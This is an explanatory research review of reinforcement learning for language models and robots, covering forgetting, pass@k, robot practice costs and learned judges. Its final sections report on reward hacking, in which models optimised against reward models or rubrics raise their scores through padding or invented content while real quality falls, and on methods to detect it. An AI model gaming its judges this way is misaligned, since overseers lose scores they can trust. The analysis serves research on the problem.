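Training a model on a new task can make it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 2025, two teams found that RL caused far less forgetting than imitation. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) on one task at a time. The imitation data contained only correct answers from a larger Llama model. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss means the model improved slightly on the other tasks.

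| Model and new task | Imitation: gain | Imitation: loss | RL: gain | RL: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

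Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, got similar results with a smaller Qwen model on math, science questions and tool use, and with a robot policy in a simulator. They attribute this to RL finding a solution close to what the model already does. Suppose two repairs of the shop's program are equally good, and the model writes repair A 30% of the time, repair B 10% of the time, and a failing repair otherwise. Discarding the failures and keeping the ratio of A to B gives 75% A and 25% B. The KL divergence from the original model is then $\log 2.5 \approx 0.92$, the lowest possible for a policy that always succeeds. A perfect copy of a demonstrator who always writes B also always succeeds, but its divergence is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$.

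The team tested this idea on a small network that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many policies were equally good. The KL divergence between the trained and original networks, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whether the network had learned by RL or by imitation. For the language models, the figure was 71%. Chen and colleagues found that the relationship didn't always hold in their own experiments.

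RL's benefit doesn't seem to come from penalizing failures. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, generating new ones as it learned, it forgot about as little as with full RL. Imitating answers from an RL-trained model also worked as well as RL, and in the digit task, imitating labels chosen to require the least change to the network beat RL. The examples therefore have to be close to what the learner would have produced, but they don't have to come from the learner itself. Chen and colleagues found that examples the model generated once, before training, weren't enough to prevent forgetting, but generating new ones at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented it.

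In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) challenge the size of the effect. They repeated some of the earlier imitation experiments with smaller updates to the model and fewer examples per update. On tool use, this lowered the new-task score by only 1.03 percentage points and preserved 9.27 points more of the model's performance on earlier skills. In the case where Llama had lost 38.5 points, imitation with better settings matched RL on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere.

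Chen and colleagues tried a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, and found that it reduced forgetting but also the gain. But they used examples the model had generated itself, and they varied only the learning rate and the length of training. Shenfeld and colleagues compared dozens of settings for each method and still found an advantage for RL, so poor tuning may not explain all of the earlier results.

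Joshi and colleagues also compared imitation with self-distillation after tuning both methods for new and old skills together. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in percentage points.

| New task | Imitation: gain | Imitation: loss | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
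| Bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The two methods are close on the first two tasks, but self-distillation is clearly better on the bar exam. On that task, if a developer accepts a loss of at most 3 points, self-distillation gains 18.5 points and imitation gains 7.3. Self-distillation also works over a wider range of settings. So on-policy training does seem to preserve old skills better, but by a much smaller margin than the 2025 results suggested. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports severe forgetting in a VLA when imitation replaced RL, but that difference might also shrink in a robot comparison with equally careful tuning.

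### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If RL only makes likely successes likelier, it may never teach a model to solve a problem that was previously beyond it. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ per attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose the original model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the first problem 60% of the time and never solves the second. Average pass@1 has risen from 6% to 30%, but average pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

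Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. On the Minerva math problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. The original models could also solve nearly all the problems that the RL models could. By contrast, a model trained to copy DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its original version at every number of attempts.

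This loss of variety resembles model collapse, since RL also trains a model on its own output. The checker keeps that output accurate, but it can't reward a good solution that the model doesn't produce. If a rare solution is missing from a group of eight attempts, training reinforces only the common ones, and the rare one may become even rarer.

One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer to a math problem by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and argues that RL does promote correct reasoning. But lucky guesses can't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The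 same pattern also appeared in programming tasks, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

Another complication is that every test limits the length of an answer. Yang compared 20 published RL models with their original versions and divided each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- "finishing", or reaching an answer before the limit
- "reliability", or being right more often once finished
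- "reach", or solving problems on which the other model finished eight attempts and got them all wrong, minus the reverse

With tight limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, whether the models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the change after RL. The original models could often solve the same problems with more tokens. On problems where RL had helped at the tighter limit, the original models' success rate rose from 44% to 80% when they had about 64,000 tokens, above the RL models' 68% at the tighter limit. Reliability on physics also rose after RL in all 16 cases where the original model already finished nearly all its answers within the training limit, by an average of 3.2 percentage points.

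Reach never added more than 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and math problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and further attempts or a reading of the solutions confirmed this for only 3.5% of them, or about five. These models had learned from stronger models' reasoning before RL, which may have left less to discover. A smaller result from November 2026 fits the pattern. In the run that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, RL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

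RL can do more than this under some conditions. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that controlled what each model had learned before RL, in which pass@128 rose only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL tasks were difficult but not out of reach. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports that RL made some programming problems solvable that the original model had never solved, with sudden improvement after a long period without progress. Yang also cites earlier work in which prolonged RL expanded the set of problems a model could solve.

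Models may gain some new abilities by combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model first learned by imitation to solve problems that chained two calculations. It then learned through RL to solve chains of three to five. When the imitation data contained the individual calculations but no chains, RL did not improve the model's performance. An earlier study found that RL could teach a model to combine skills it had learned only separately, so it is still unclear how much a model must already know before RL can help.

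Tool-using agents are a natural place to look for such combinations. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching a small collection of texts. For the hardest type of question, the agent needed the result of one search to write the next, for instance to find a film's director and then the director's nationality. The team trained one copy by RL and another by imitation on the same 200 questions, then gave each model 64 attempts at 100 new questions of each type.

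| Type of problem | Original model | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the RL agent solved five questions that the original model never solved, and failed on one that the original model had solved. This is weak evidence that RL taught a new ability, since two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in five. The evidence for a difference between RL and imitation is stronger, because the RL agent solved nine of these questions that the imitation-trained agent couldn't, and the imitation-trained agent solved only one that the RL agent couldn't. On independent searches, which the demonstrations showed in full, imitation worked about as well as RL.

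## What do robots gain by practicing, and what does it cost?

Like language models, robots become more reliable when they practice tasks they can already partly do. They also become faster. In tests from 2025 and 2026, 160 to about 1,900 real attempts were enough for a large improvement on a single task. But each attempt can occupy a robot for several minutes, and people still have to reset scenes, judge results and step in when something goes wrong. Faster computers save only a small part of this time and labor.

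### How RECAP labels good and bad actions

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, the method Physical Intelligence used to train the VLA π\*0.6 on its own attempts. An attempt at making an espresso can take minutes but be judged only once, and the action that ruined it may have come long before the failure. The accompanying post, *π\*0.6* (Physical Intelligence, 2025), gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee. If the robot grasps the portafilter at a bad angle, it later struggles to lock it into the machine, so training should discourage the grasp rather than the insertion.

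RECAP works in four steps:

1. Train a value function, a network that predicts from the camera images and the instruction how many more steps the robot needs to finish. It learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and the VLA trains on the same data.
2. Fine-tune the VLA on demonstrations of one task, then let it attempt that task on real robots. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over when the robot goes wrong and steers it back on course.
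3. Retrain the value function on the new attempts and use it to label each action as better or worse than expected.
4. Train the VLA on all the data for the task, with the label as an extra input. Return to step 2 if another round seems worthwhile.

The labels come from a simple reward. Each step costs 1, finishing costs nothing more, and a failure brings a large penalty. If $V(o_t)$ is the predicted total reward from observation $o_t$ onward, the advantage of the action at step $t$ is

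$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{49} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

The robot executes 50 commands a second, so this formula covers the next second. Suppose the value function predicts 400 more steps as the gripper reaches for a mug, so $V(o_t) = -400$. If one second later it predicts 300 more steps, the advantage is $-50 - 300 + 400 = +50$, which means the robot is one second ahead of the earlier prediction. If the mug slips instead and the prediction rises to 600 steps, the advantage is −250.

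The label is the text "Advantage: positive" if $A_t$ is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from new attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly, only about 10% counted as positive. When the robot is in use, it always receives the positive label.

Training is still a form of imitation, but the policy learns which behavior belongs with each label, so even bad actions are useful. The team chose this approach partly because many RL methods need the exact probability of each action, which a model like π\*0.6 can't easily compute. They also tried an approximate version of PPO, a standard RL method, on the same T-shirt data, but its throughput was far lower.

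The human operator's actions always get the positive label. As in DAgger, these corrections cover situations caused by the policy's own mistakes. But a takeover can be clumsy, as Amin and colleagues acknowledge. *ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoids with dexterous hands, treats human takeovers as data of mixed quality and learns which parts are worth copying.

### What practice added to demonstrations

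The table compares two versions of π\*0.6, one after practice and one after fine-tuning on demonstrations. Throughput is the number of successes per hour, so it reflects both speed and reliability.

| Task | Unaided attempts | Attempts with corrections | Time limit in tests | Throughput after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 0 | 200 seconds | Up 50% |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | 500 seconds | More than doubled |
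| Making a double espresso | 414 | 429 | 200 seconds | More than doubled |
| Assembling and labeling boxes | 1,200 | 720 | 600 seconds | About doubled |

With practice, failures fell by about half on varied laundry and espresso. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the team scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. On T-shirts and shorts, training on demonstrations had already brought the model close to its maximum success rate, so most of the gain was in speed. Box throughput fell after the first round of practice and rose only after the second. In the longest run, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

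The team trained a separate specialist for each task and tested it in the setting where it had practiced, so these gains don't show whether practicing with boxes helps a robot fold shirts.

In a revised version of their paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) also tested what the unaided attempts contribute. The policy for T-shirts and shorts performed worse without them. But the practice rounds on that task included no corrections, so the test seems to show what practice adds to demonstrations, not to corrections. The team reports that the relative value of corrections and unaided attempts depends on the task, and that using both generally works best.

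*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for training a fleet of robots, provides a cleaner comparison. A critic model divides each unaided attempt into stretches where the robot makes progress, does nothing, causes a failure or recovers from one. HELP trains on the progress and the recoveries and discards the rest, whereas RECAP keeps bad actions and labels them. With the same amount of human correction, adding the progress and recovery stretches produced 1.2 to 3.4 times the gain in throughput that corrections alone produced, and 1.5 to 3 times the gain in success rate.

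Practice can also fix a specific recurring mistake. In another RECAP experiment, the robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, but it often left the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text of the 2025 paper describes this as learning without any corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much people contributed.

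### When the robot never succeeds

RECAP's initial fine-tuning on demonstrations is meant to produce a policy good enough to practice usefully, because a policy that always fails learns nothing from a pass-or-fail score. But a robot's failed attempt often achieves something else. A robot told to put a mug in the sink might put a sponge there instead, which is a good example of how to put a sponge in the sink.

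*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses such failures during training with GRPO, the method that compares attempts within a group. A vision-language model takes a video of a failed attempt and a list of the objects in the scene, and writes an instruction that fits what the robot did. It can output "Nothing" if the robot didn't touch anything. In a second query, the same model scores every attempt in the group against the new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if the outcome is unclear. The policy then trains on the original task and the relabeled one together.

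The policy produced these actions while following the original instruction $g$, but it now trains on them under the new instruction $g'$. The update corrects for the difference with the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, g')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t, g)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that made the attempt and $\pi_\theta$ is the one in training. An exact correction would multiply the ratios for all steps up to $t$. The median product was about $2 \times 10^{-12}$, which would leave most attempts with almost no influence. The team therefore uses the ratio for the current step alone, which has a median of 0.94, and accepts a small bias.

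In simulation, the method matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts. The content of the new instructions was essential. The policy learned to close a microwave door 94% of the time, but when the team shuffled the instructions among groups of attempts, its success rate fell to zero.

In one test, a real Franka arm had to put a green container in a bowl. The policy's success rate began at 0%, often because it grabbed a roll of tape whatever the instruction was. After 160 attempts, the success rate reached 56% with relabeling and 22% with ordinary GRPO. Each attempt lasted up to 30 seconds, so 160 attempts took no more than 80 minutes of robot movement.

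The result is promising, but the test was small. The team trained each method once, on one task, so another run could give a different gap between the methods. A person scored the attempts on the original task, and the 160 attempts don't include those used for testing. The starting policy was also more capable than 0% suggests, because it lacked the right combination of skills more than the basic skills themselves. It had learned from 180 demonstrations of nine related tasks, three of which involved moving the same green container and four the bowl.

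A similar problem arises in long tasks. In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 18 simulated kitchen tasks with several steps each. Once a policy had stalled, it made no further progress in 97% of continuations, although it could usually perform the individual steps. The team had a vision-language model watch the robot and name the next step. They then trained the policy on the resulting successes, giving it only the overall instruction.

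| Added training data | Success without a coach |
|---|---|
| None | 47.4% |
| More human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| The policy's own successes | 51.9% |
| Successes with a coach that saw only images | 56.8% |
| Successes with a coach that read a text description of the objects and the robot instead of images | 59.3% |

The last four cases used the same amount of added data. A policy's own successes helped only a little because they mostly repeated what it could already do. The coached successes used the same motor skills, but in sequences the policy rarely completed alone.

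### Practicing in a simulator

Practice in a simulator uses no robot time. Jin and colleagues relied on it without any real data. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, add real demonstrations to keep the policy suited to the real robot. Their method, RL-Co, first trains the policy to imitate 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones per task. The policy then practices in the simulator while training reduces the loss

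$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ comes from the simulated attempts, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$ is the imitation loss on the real demonstrations, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The second term works as an anchor. RL often causes little forgetting, but every practice image here is simulated, so the policy could otherwise drift away from what works with real images.

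The table gives real-world success rates for π0.5.

| Training | Pick and place | Push a cube | Open a drawer | Close a drawer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations | 71.9% | 0% | 0% | 35% | 26.7% |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 68.8% | 10% | 10% | 95% | 45.9% |
| The same, then simulated practice | 81.3% | 18.3% | 65% | 100% | 66.1% |

Most of the benefit of practice came from opening the drawer, where successes rose from 2 to 13 in 20 trials. The gain on pick and place could be chance. OpenVLA, an older VLA, showed a similar pattern, with averages of 9.1%, 40.0% and 64.0%. The team tested only one trained policy per condition, but the overall gain is more convincing because two quite different models showed it. Pushing the right cube on instruction remained difficult, and someone had to build a simulated version of each task.

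### Letting the robot choose its next task

After a real attempt, somebody usually has to put the objects back. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, avoid most resets by letting the outcome of one attempt become the start of the next. If a cube is in the bowl, the robot can practice taking it out. Their system, FIND, uses a vision-language model to work out which tasks from a fixed list are possible in the current scene. Among these, it favors the ones the robot does badly. If $\hat{p}_i$ is the recent success rate on task $i$, the chance of choosing that task is proportional to

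$$w_i = \max(\epsilon,\, 1 - \hat{p}_i)$$

The small number $\epsilon$ keeps mastered tasks in the rotation, so the system can detect if the robot gets worse at them. The vision-language model then compares images from before and after each attempt to determine whether the attempt succeeded. FIND leaves π0.5 unchanged and trains a small extra network to adjust the movements π0.5 produces.

People judged the final result independently, and average success over eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. Unlike RECAP's specialists, a single policy improved on several tasks, although all of them were in the same workspace.

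In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts without any human scoring. People still had to restore the scene 30 times, about once every 12 minutes. The system also trained on demonstrations, and Fang and colleagues assume that the robot starts with some ability at every listed task.

Practice described as "autonomous" can still involve a lot of human work. The T-shirt attempts in the RECAP experiment were autonomous in that no operator took over, but people still judged the folds and reset the scenes. Other systems mix human actions directly into the practice data. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a single-robot RL baseline that draws half of each training batch from demonstrations and human corrections when these are available.

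### What does an attempt cost?

In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) had a homemade robot arm move a cube into a tray and back over repeated attempts. They recorded the time taken, the total movement of the joints as a rough measure of wear, and each occasion when a person had to help. The policies didn't learn during the test, so it didn't measure any benefit from practice.

In the first session, successful attempts took 18 to 40 seconds, while failures could run to the 48-second limit. Failures took up 56% of the time the policies were running, although they were fewer than half of the attempts. In later sessions with a 79% success rate, failures took up 27% of the time. An unskilled robot therefore spends more time on each attempt and has fewer successes to learn from. The arm also needed about five seconds to return to its starting position after each attempt. Without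 this step, one policy had failed all five of its attempts, because its demonstrations always began from that position.

This rough estimate compares the cost of practice for a robot and a language model. Suppose a robot attempt takes 50 seconds, including the return to the starting position, and a language-model attempt takes 5,000 tokens. The robot arm costs $30,000 and lasts 10,000 hours, which is $3 an hour. An operator costs $30 an hour and watches either one arm or six. Six matches HELP, in which two people supervise twelve robots. The language model runs on a graphics processor that costs $2.50 an hour and generates 2,500 tokens a second across many parallel attempts.

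| | 10,000 robot attempts | 10,000 text attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Machine time | 139 arm-hours | 5.6 processor-hours |
| Machine cost | $420 | $14 |
| Supervision | $690 to $4,170 | None |
| Total | $1,110 to $4,590 | $14 |
| Machines needed to finish in an hour | 139 arms | 6 processors |

On these assumptions, a robot attempt costs roughly 80 to 330 times as much as a text attempt. The ratio would be smaller for a coding agent that writes 50,000 tokens and runs a test suite, because each of its attempts would cost at least ten times as much as a text attempt in the table. The ratio would be larger for a robot that assembles boxes. If every attempt in the RECAP experiment had run to the ten-minute limit, the box task alone would have taken 320 robot-hours.

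Computing is also a significant part of the cost of robot practice. Amin and colleagues used an average of about 200 hours on H100 graphics processors for each round of RECAP, which would cost $500 at $2.50 an hour. With a limit of 200 seconds each, the 843 espresso attempts would take at most 47 hours, and paying one operator for that time would cost about $1,400.

Faster computers lower the cost of training and can shorten the 100 to 150 milliseconds π\*0.6 takes to compute its next movements. They also speed up relabeling, which took Xu's team about 155 seconds per training step on eight H100s in simulation. But they don't make a coffee grinder run faster, protect gears from wear or retrieve a cube that has fallen off the table. Practice shortens attempts, as RECAP's higher throughput shows, but an attempt can't take less time than the physical task requires.

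Practicing in a simulator replaces most of these physical demands with computation, but introduces the simulator's errors. Adding robots instead keeps the physics correct and shortens the wait, but doesn't reduce the resources each attempt needs. In HELP, one operator watches the robots and resets the scenes, and a second takes over remotely. This arrangement produced success rates of 80% to 95% on four tasks, with 1.7 to 4.2 times the original throughput. But a much larger fleet would need more trained people, and Zhai and colleagues report that training a skilled remote operator often takes weeks or even months.

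## Who judges an attempt when no exact checker exists?

The people who watched robots practice judged whether each attempt succeeded, as a test suite does for a coding agent. When no program can make that judgment, developers rely on a person, a reward model trained on human judgments, or a general-purpose model that follows written criteria. Learned judges have improved both language models and robot policies. But if training optimizes a policy too heavily for a learned judge's score, the score keeps rising while the quality of the work falls.

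| Attempt | Usual judge | What the judge has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| A formal mathematical proof | Proof checker | Every step of the proof |
| A repair to a program | Test suite | The program's behavior in the tested cases |
| Putting a mug in a simulated sink | Script in the simulator | The mug's exact position |
| Putting a mug in a real sink | Person or model | Camera images |
| Writing an email to a customer | Person or model | The text |

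Exact checks cover large areas of a language model's useful work, although some test suites are faulty. But they usually cover a robot's work only in a simulator.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Suppose the online shop has to write to the customers it charged twice. Most people find it easier to choose the better of two emails than to give each a consistent grade. Developers therefore collect pairs of answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same request $x$, along with a person's choice. They train a reward model $r$ to give each answer a number, using the Bradley–Terry model of preferences:

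$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_l) - r(x,y_w)}\right)$$

Suppose a reward model gives a plain apology email a score of 1.2 and a legalistic one 0.4. The difference of 0.8 corresponds to a predicted 69% chance that a person prefers the plain email. If the person does prefer it, the loss is 0.37, and training widens the difference a little. If the person prefers the legalistic email, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes the scores more strongly in the opposite direction. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself.

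*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reward models choose among four answers, usually one good and three bad. Most of the 1,865 prompts were unpublished requests from real users. The best model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1% across six areas, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more general model, averaged 79.5%. The best model scored 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", which a short program could check perfectly.

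Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's benchmark score predicted how useful it was for selecting answers. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results from picking the best of 16 answers. The scores predicted RL results much less well. When the team trained one policy with 17 different reward models, those with scores anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% worked about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring models brought little improvement, apparently because they came from a different base model than the policy did. The team therefore advises developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe rather than download the model itself.

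### Judging with written criteria

A developer can also give a language model a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. The judge outputs $s_k = 1$ if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. With weights $w_k$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The rubric for the shop's email might give 3 points for stating the refund, 2 for giving its date and 1 for apologizing. An email that states the refund and apologizes but leaves out the date gets $4/6 \approx 0.67$.

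*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes how to generate rubrics in bulk for questions in medicine and science. For each question, a language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, each marked essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Much of the information about what is correct therefore comes from the reference answer, and the judge mainly has to recognize it when an attempt words it differently.

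*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check rubric criteria with a definite target, such as a date or a list, and a language model to judge the rest. This avoids using a learned judge for the kind of instruction that reward models handled worst in *RewardBench 2*.

Model judges are cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports an experiment in which judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps. The trained model improved most on style, phrasing and format, but still failed some criteria about content and facts. A policy can't learn a missing fact from a score that only marks its answer as wrong, though it can learn a format from a few examples.

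### When a higher score means worse work

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a judge's score $J$ for an answer $y$ into three parts:

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the judge's bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises $B$ while $r_{\text{true}}$ stays level or falls.

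Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices between pairs of answers. They could then optimize a policy for a small model's score and use the large model to measure the policy's "true" quality.

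One way to push is best-of-$n$ selection, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest learned score. The KL divergence between this selection and the original policy is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 64$, this is $4.16 - 0.98 \approx 3.2$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, about 1.8 in this case, the gain in true quality followed the curve

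$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The table uses $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, chosen only to show the shape.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

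Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, or about 150 answers here, but the learned score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. With RL, quality rose and fell in a similar way, following the curve $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. Training the reward models on more comparisons improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000, the models were barely better than chance. Penalizing KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping training early.

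Independent, normally distributed noise in the learned score can't explain the fall, because selecting for a score with such noise would still raise true quality, though by less than the score suggests. The reward model's mistakes must therefore have some pattern that selection can exploit. For example, they might be larger for unusual answers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, the average gain in true quality $\Delta$ satisfies

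$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the quality of possible answers varies and $p$ is the share of them that suit a given request. If $p$ is 0.1, then 1,000 comparisons can support a divergence of about 5.3 nats, and going further can't raise the limit. A million comparisons can support 12.2 nats. So a thousand times as much data raises the maximum gain by only about 50%.

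The proof assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about answers outside the data. Real reward models do generalize to new answers, but the square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. These experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people.

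A judge may also apply every criterion in a rubric correctly and still reward a bad answer. The rubric for the shop's email, for example, doesn't penalize padding or invented explanations. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trained model beat its original version when strong judges used the rubric, but lost when judges of the same class compared the answers without one. Using stronger judges during training reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

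*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect reward hacking during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger model from another family score the same answers. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one judge is more lenient, but a growing gap is a sign of reward hacking. As a remedy, the paper proposes leaving out a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each step, so the policy can't adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead proposes repairing the rubric before training starts.

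### Judging a robot from video

A robot's automatic success detector can introduce errors even without RL. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out that when a detector marks a failed episode as a success, the episode enters the training set as a good example. A policy trained by imitation then learns to repeat the failure.

Vision-language models can judge many tasks without a special detector for each. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how well they do this with a test built from 2,831 real robot episodes with 14 types of robot. A model receives a video and an instruction and scores the final result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

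Public robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so the team had to create examples of failure. For some, they kept the video of a success and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for instance, becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. This reverses the relabeling in the previous section, which turned failures into successes at another task. The team also cut videos short, so that the task was only partly done. A person checked every example in the test.

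The table shows the average error in points on the whole test and on the 1,000 episodes from RoboArena, where people had scored the policies' own successes and failures.

| Model | Whole test | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before RoboReward training | 0.89 | 0.85 |
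| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The RoboArena column is probably the fairer comparison. GPT-5 mini helped write and filter the artificial failures, and the people who checked them could read its reasoning. This may be why GPT-5 mini beat the larger GPT-5. RoboReward was also trained on artificial failures from the same process. It still had the lowest error on RoboArena, but its lead over the untrained Qwen model shrank from 0.23 points to 0.08.

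The artificial failures still helped in training. Without them, a smaller RoboReward model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 on the whole test but stayed about the same on RoboArena. *DenseReward* (2026) creates synthetic failures differently, with a program that disturbs a robot's grasps and planned movements. Because the program causes each failure, it can label every moment of the episode without human help.

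Lee and colleagues then used RL to train a real robot arm on two new tasks, with a different judge for each run. Training lasted 6,000 steps, or at least 86 attempts. The table shows how many of 20 trials succeeded.

| Judge during training | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 2 | 9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 10 | 16 |
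| Person | 15 | 18 |

A learned judge provided much of the benefit of a human one. With so few trials, the remaining gap between RoboReward and the human judge could be due to chance, but the difference between the two models on the monkey task is less likely to be.

Some of Gemini's mistakes would be obvious to a person. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. When the team asked Gemini to describe the failed attempt, it described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling the box. Gemini also gave full marks when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel. RL would reinforce holding the monkey there as strongly as letting go of it.

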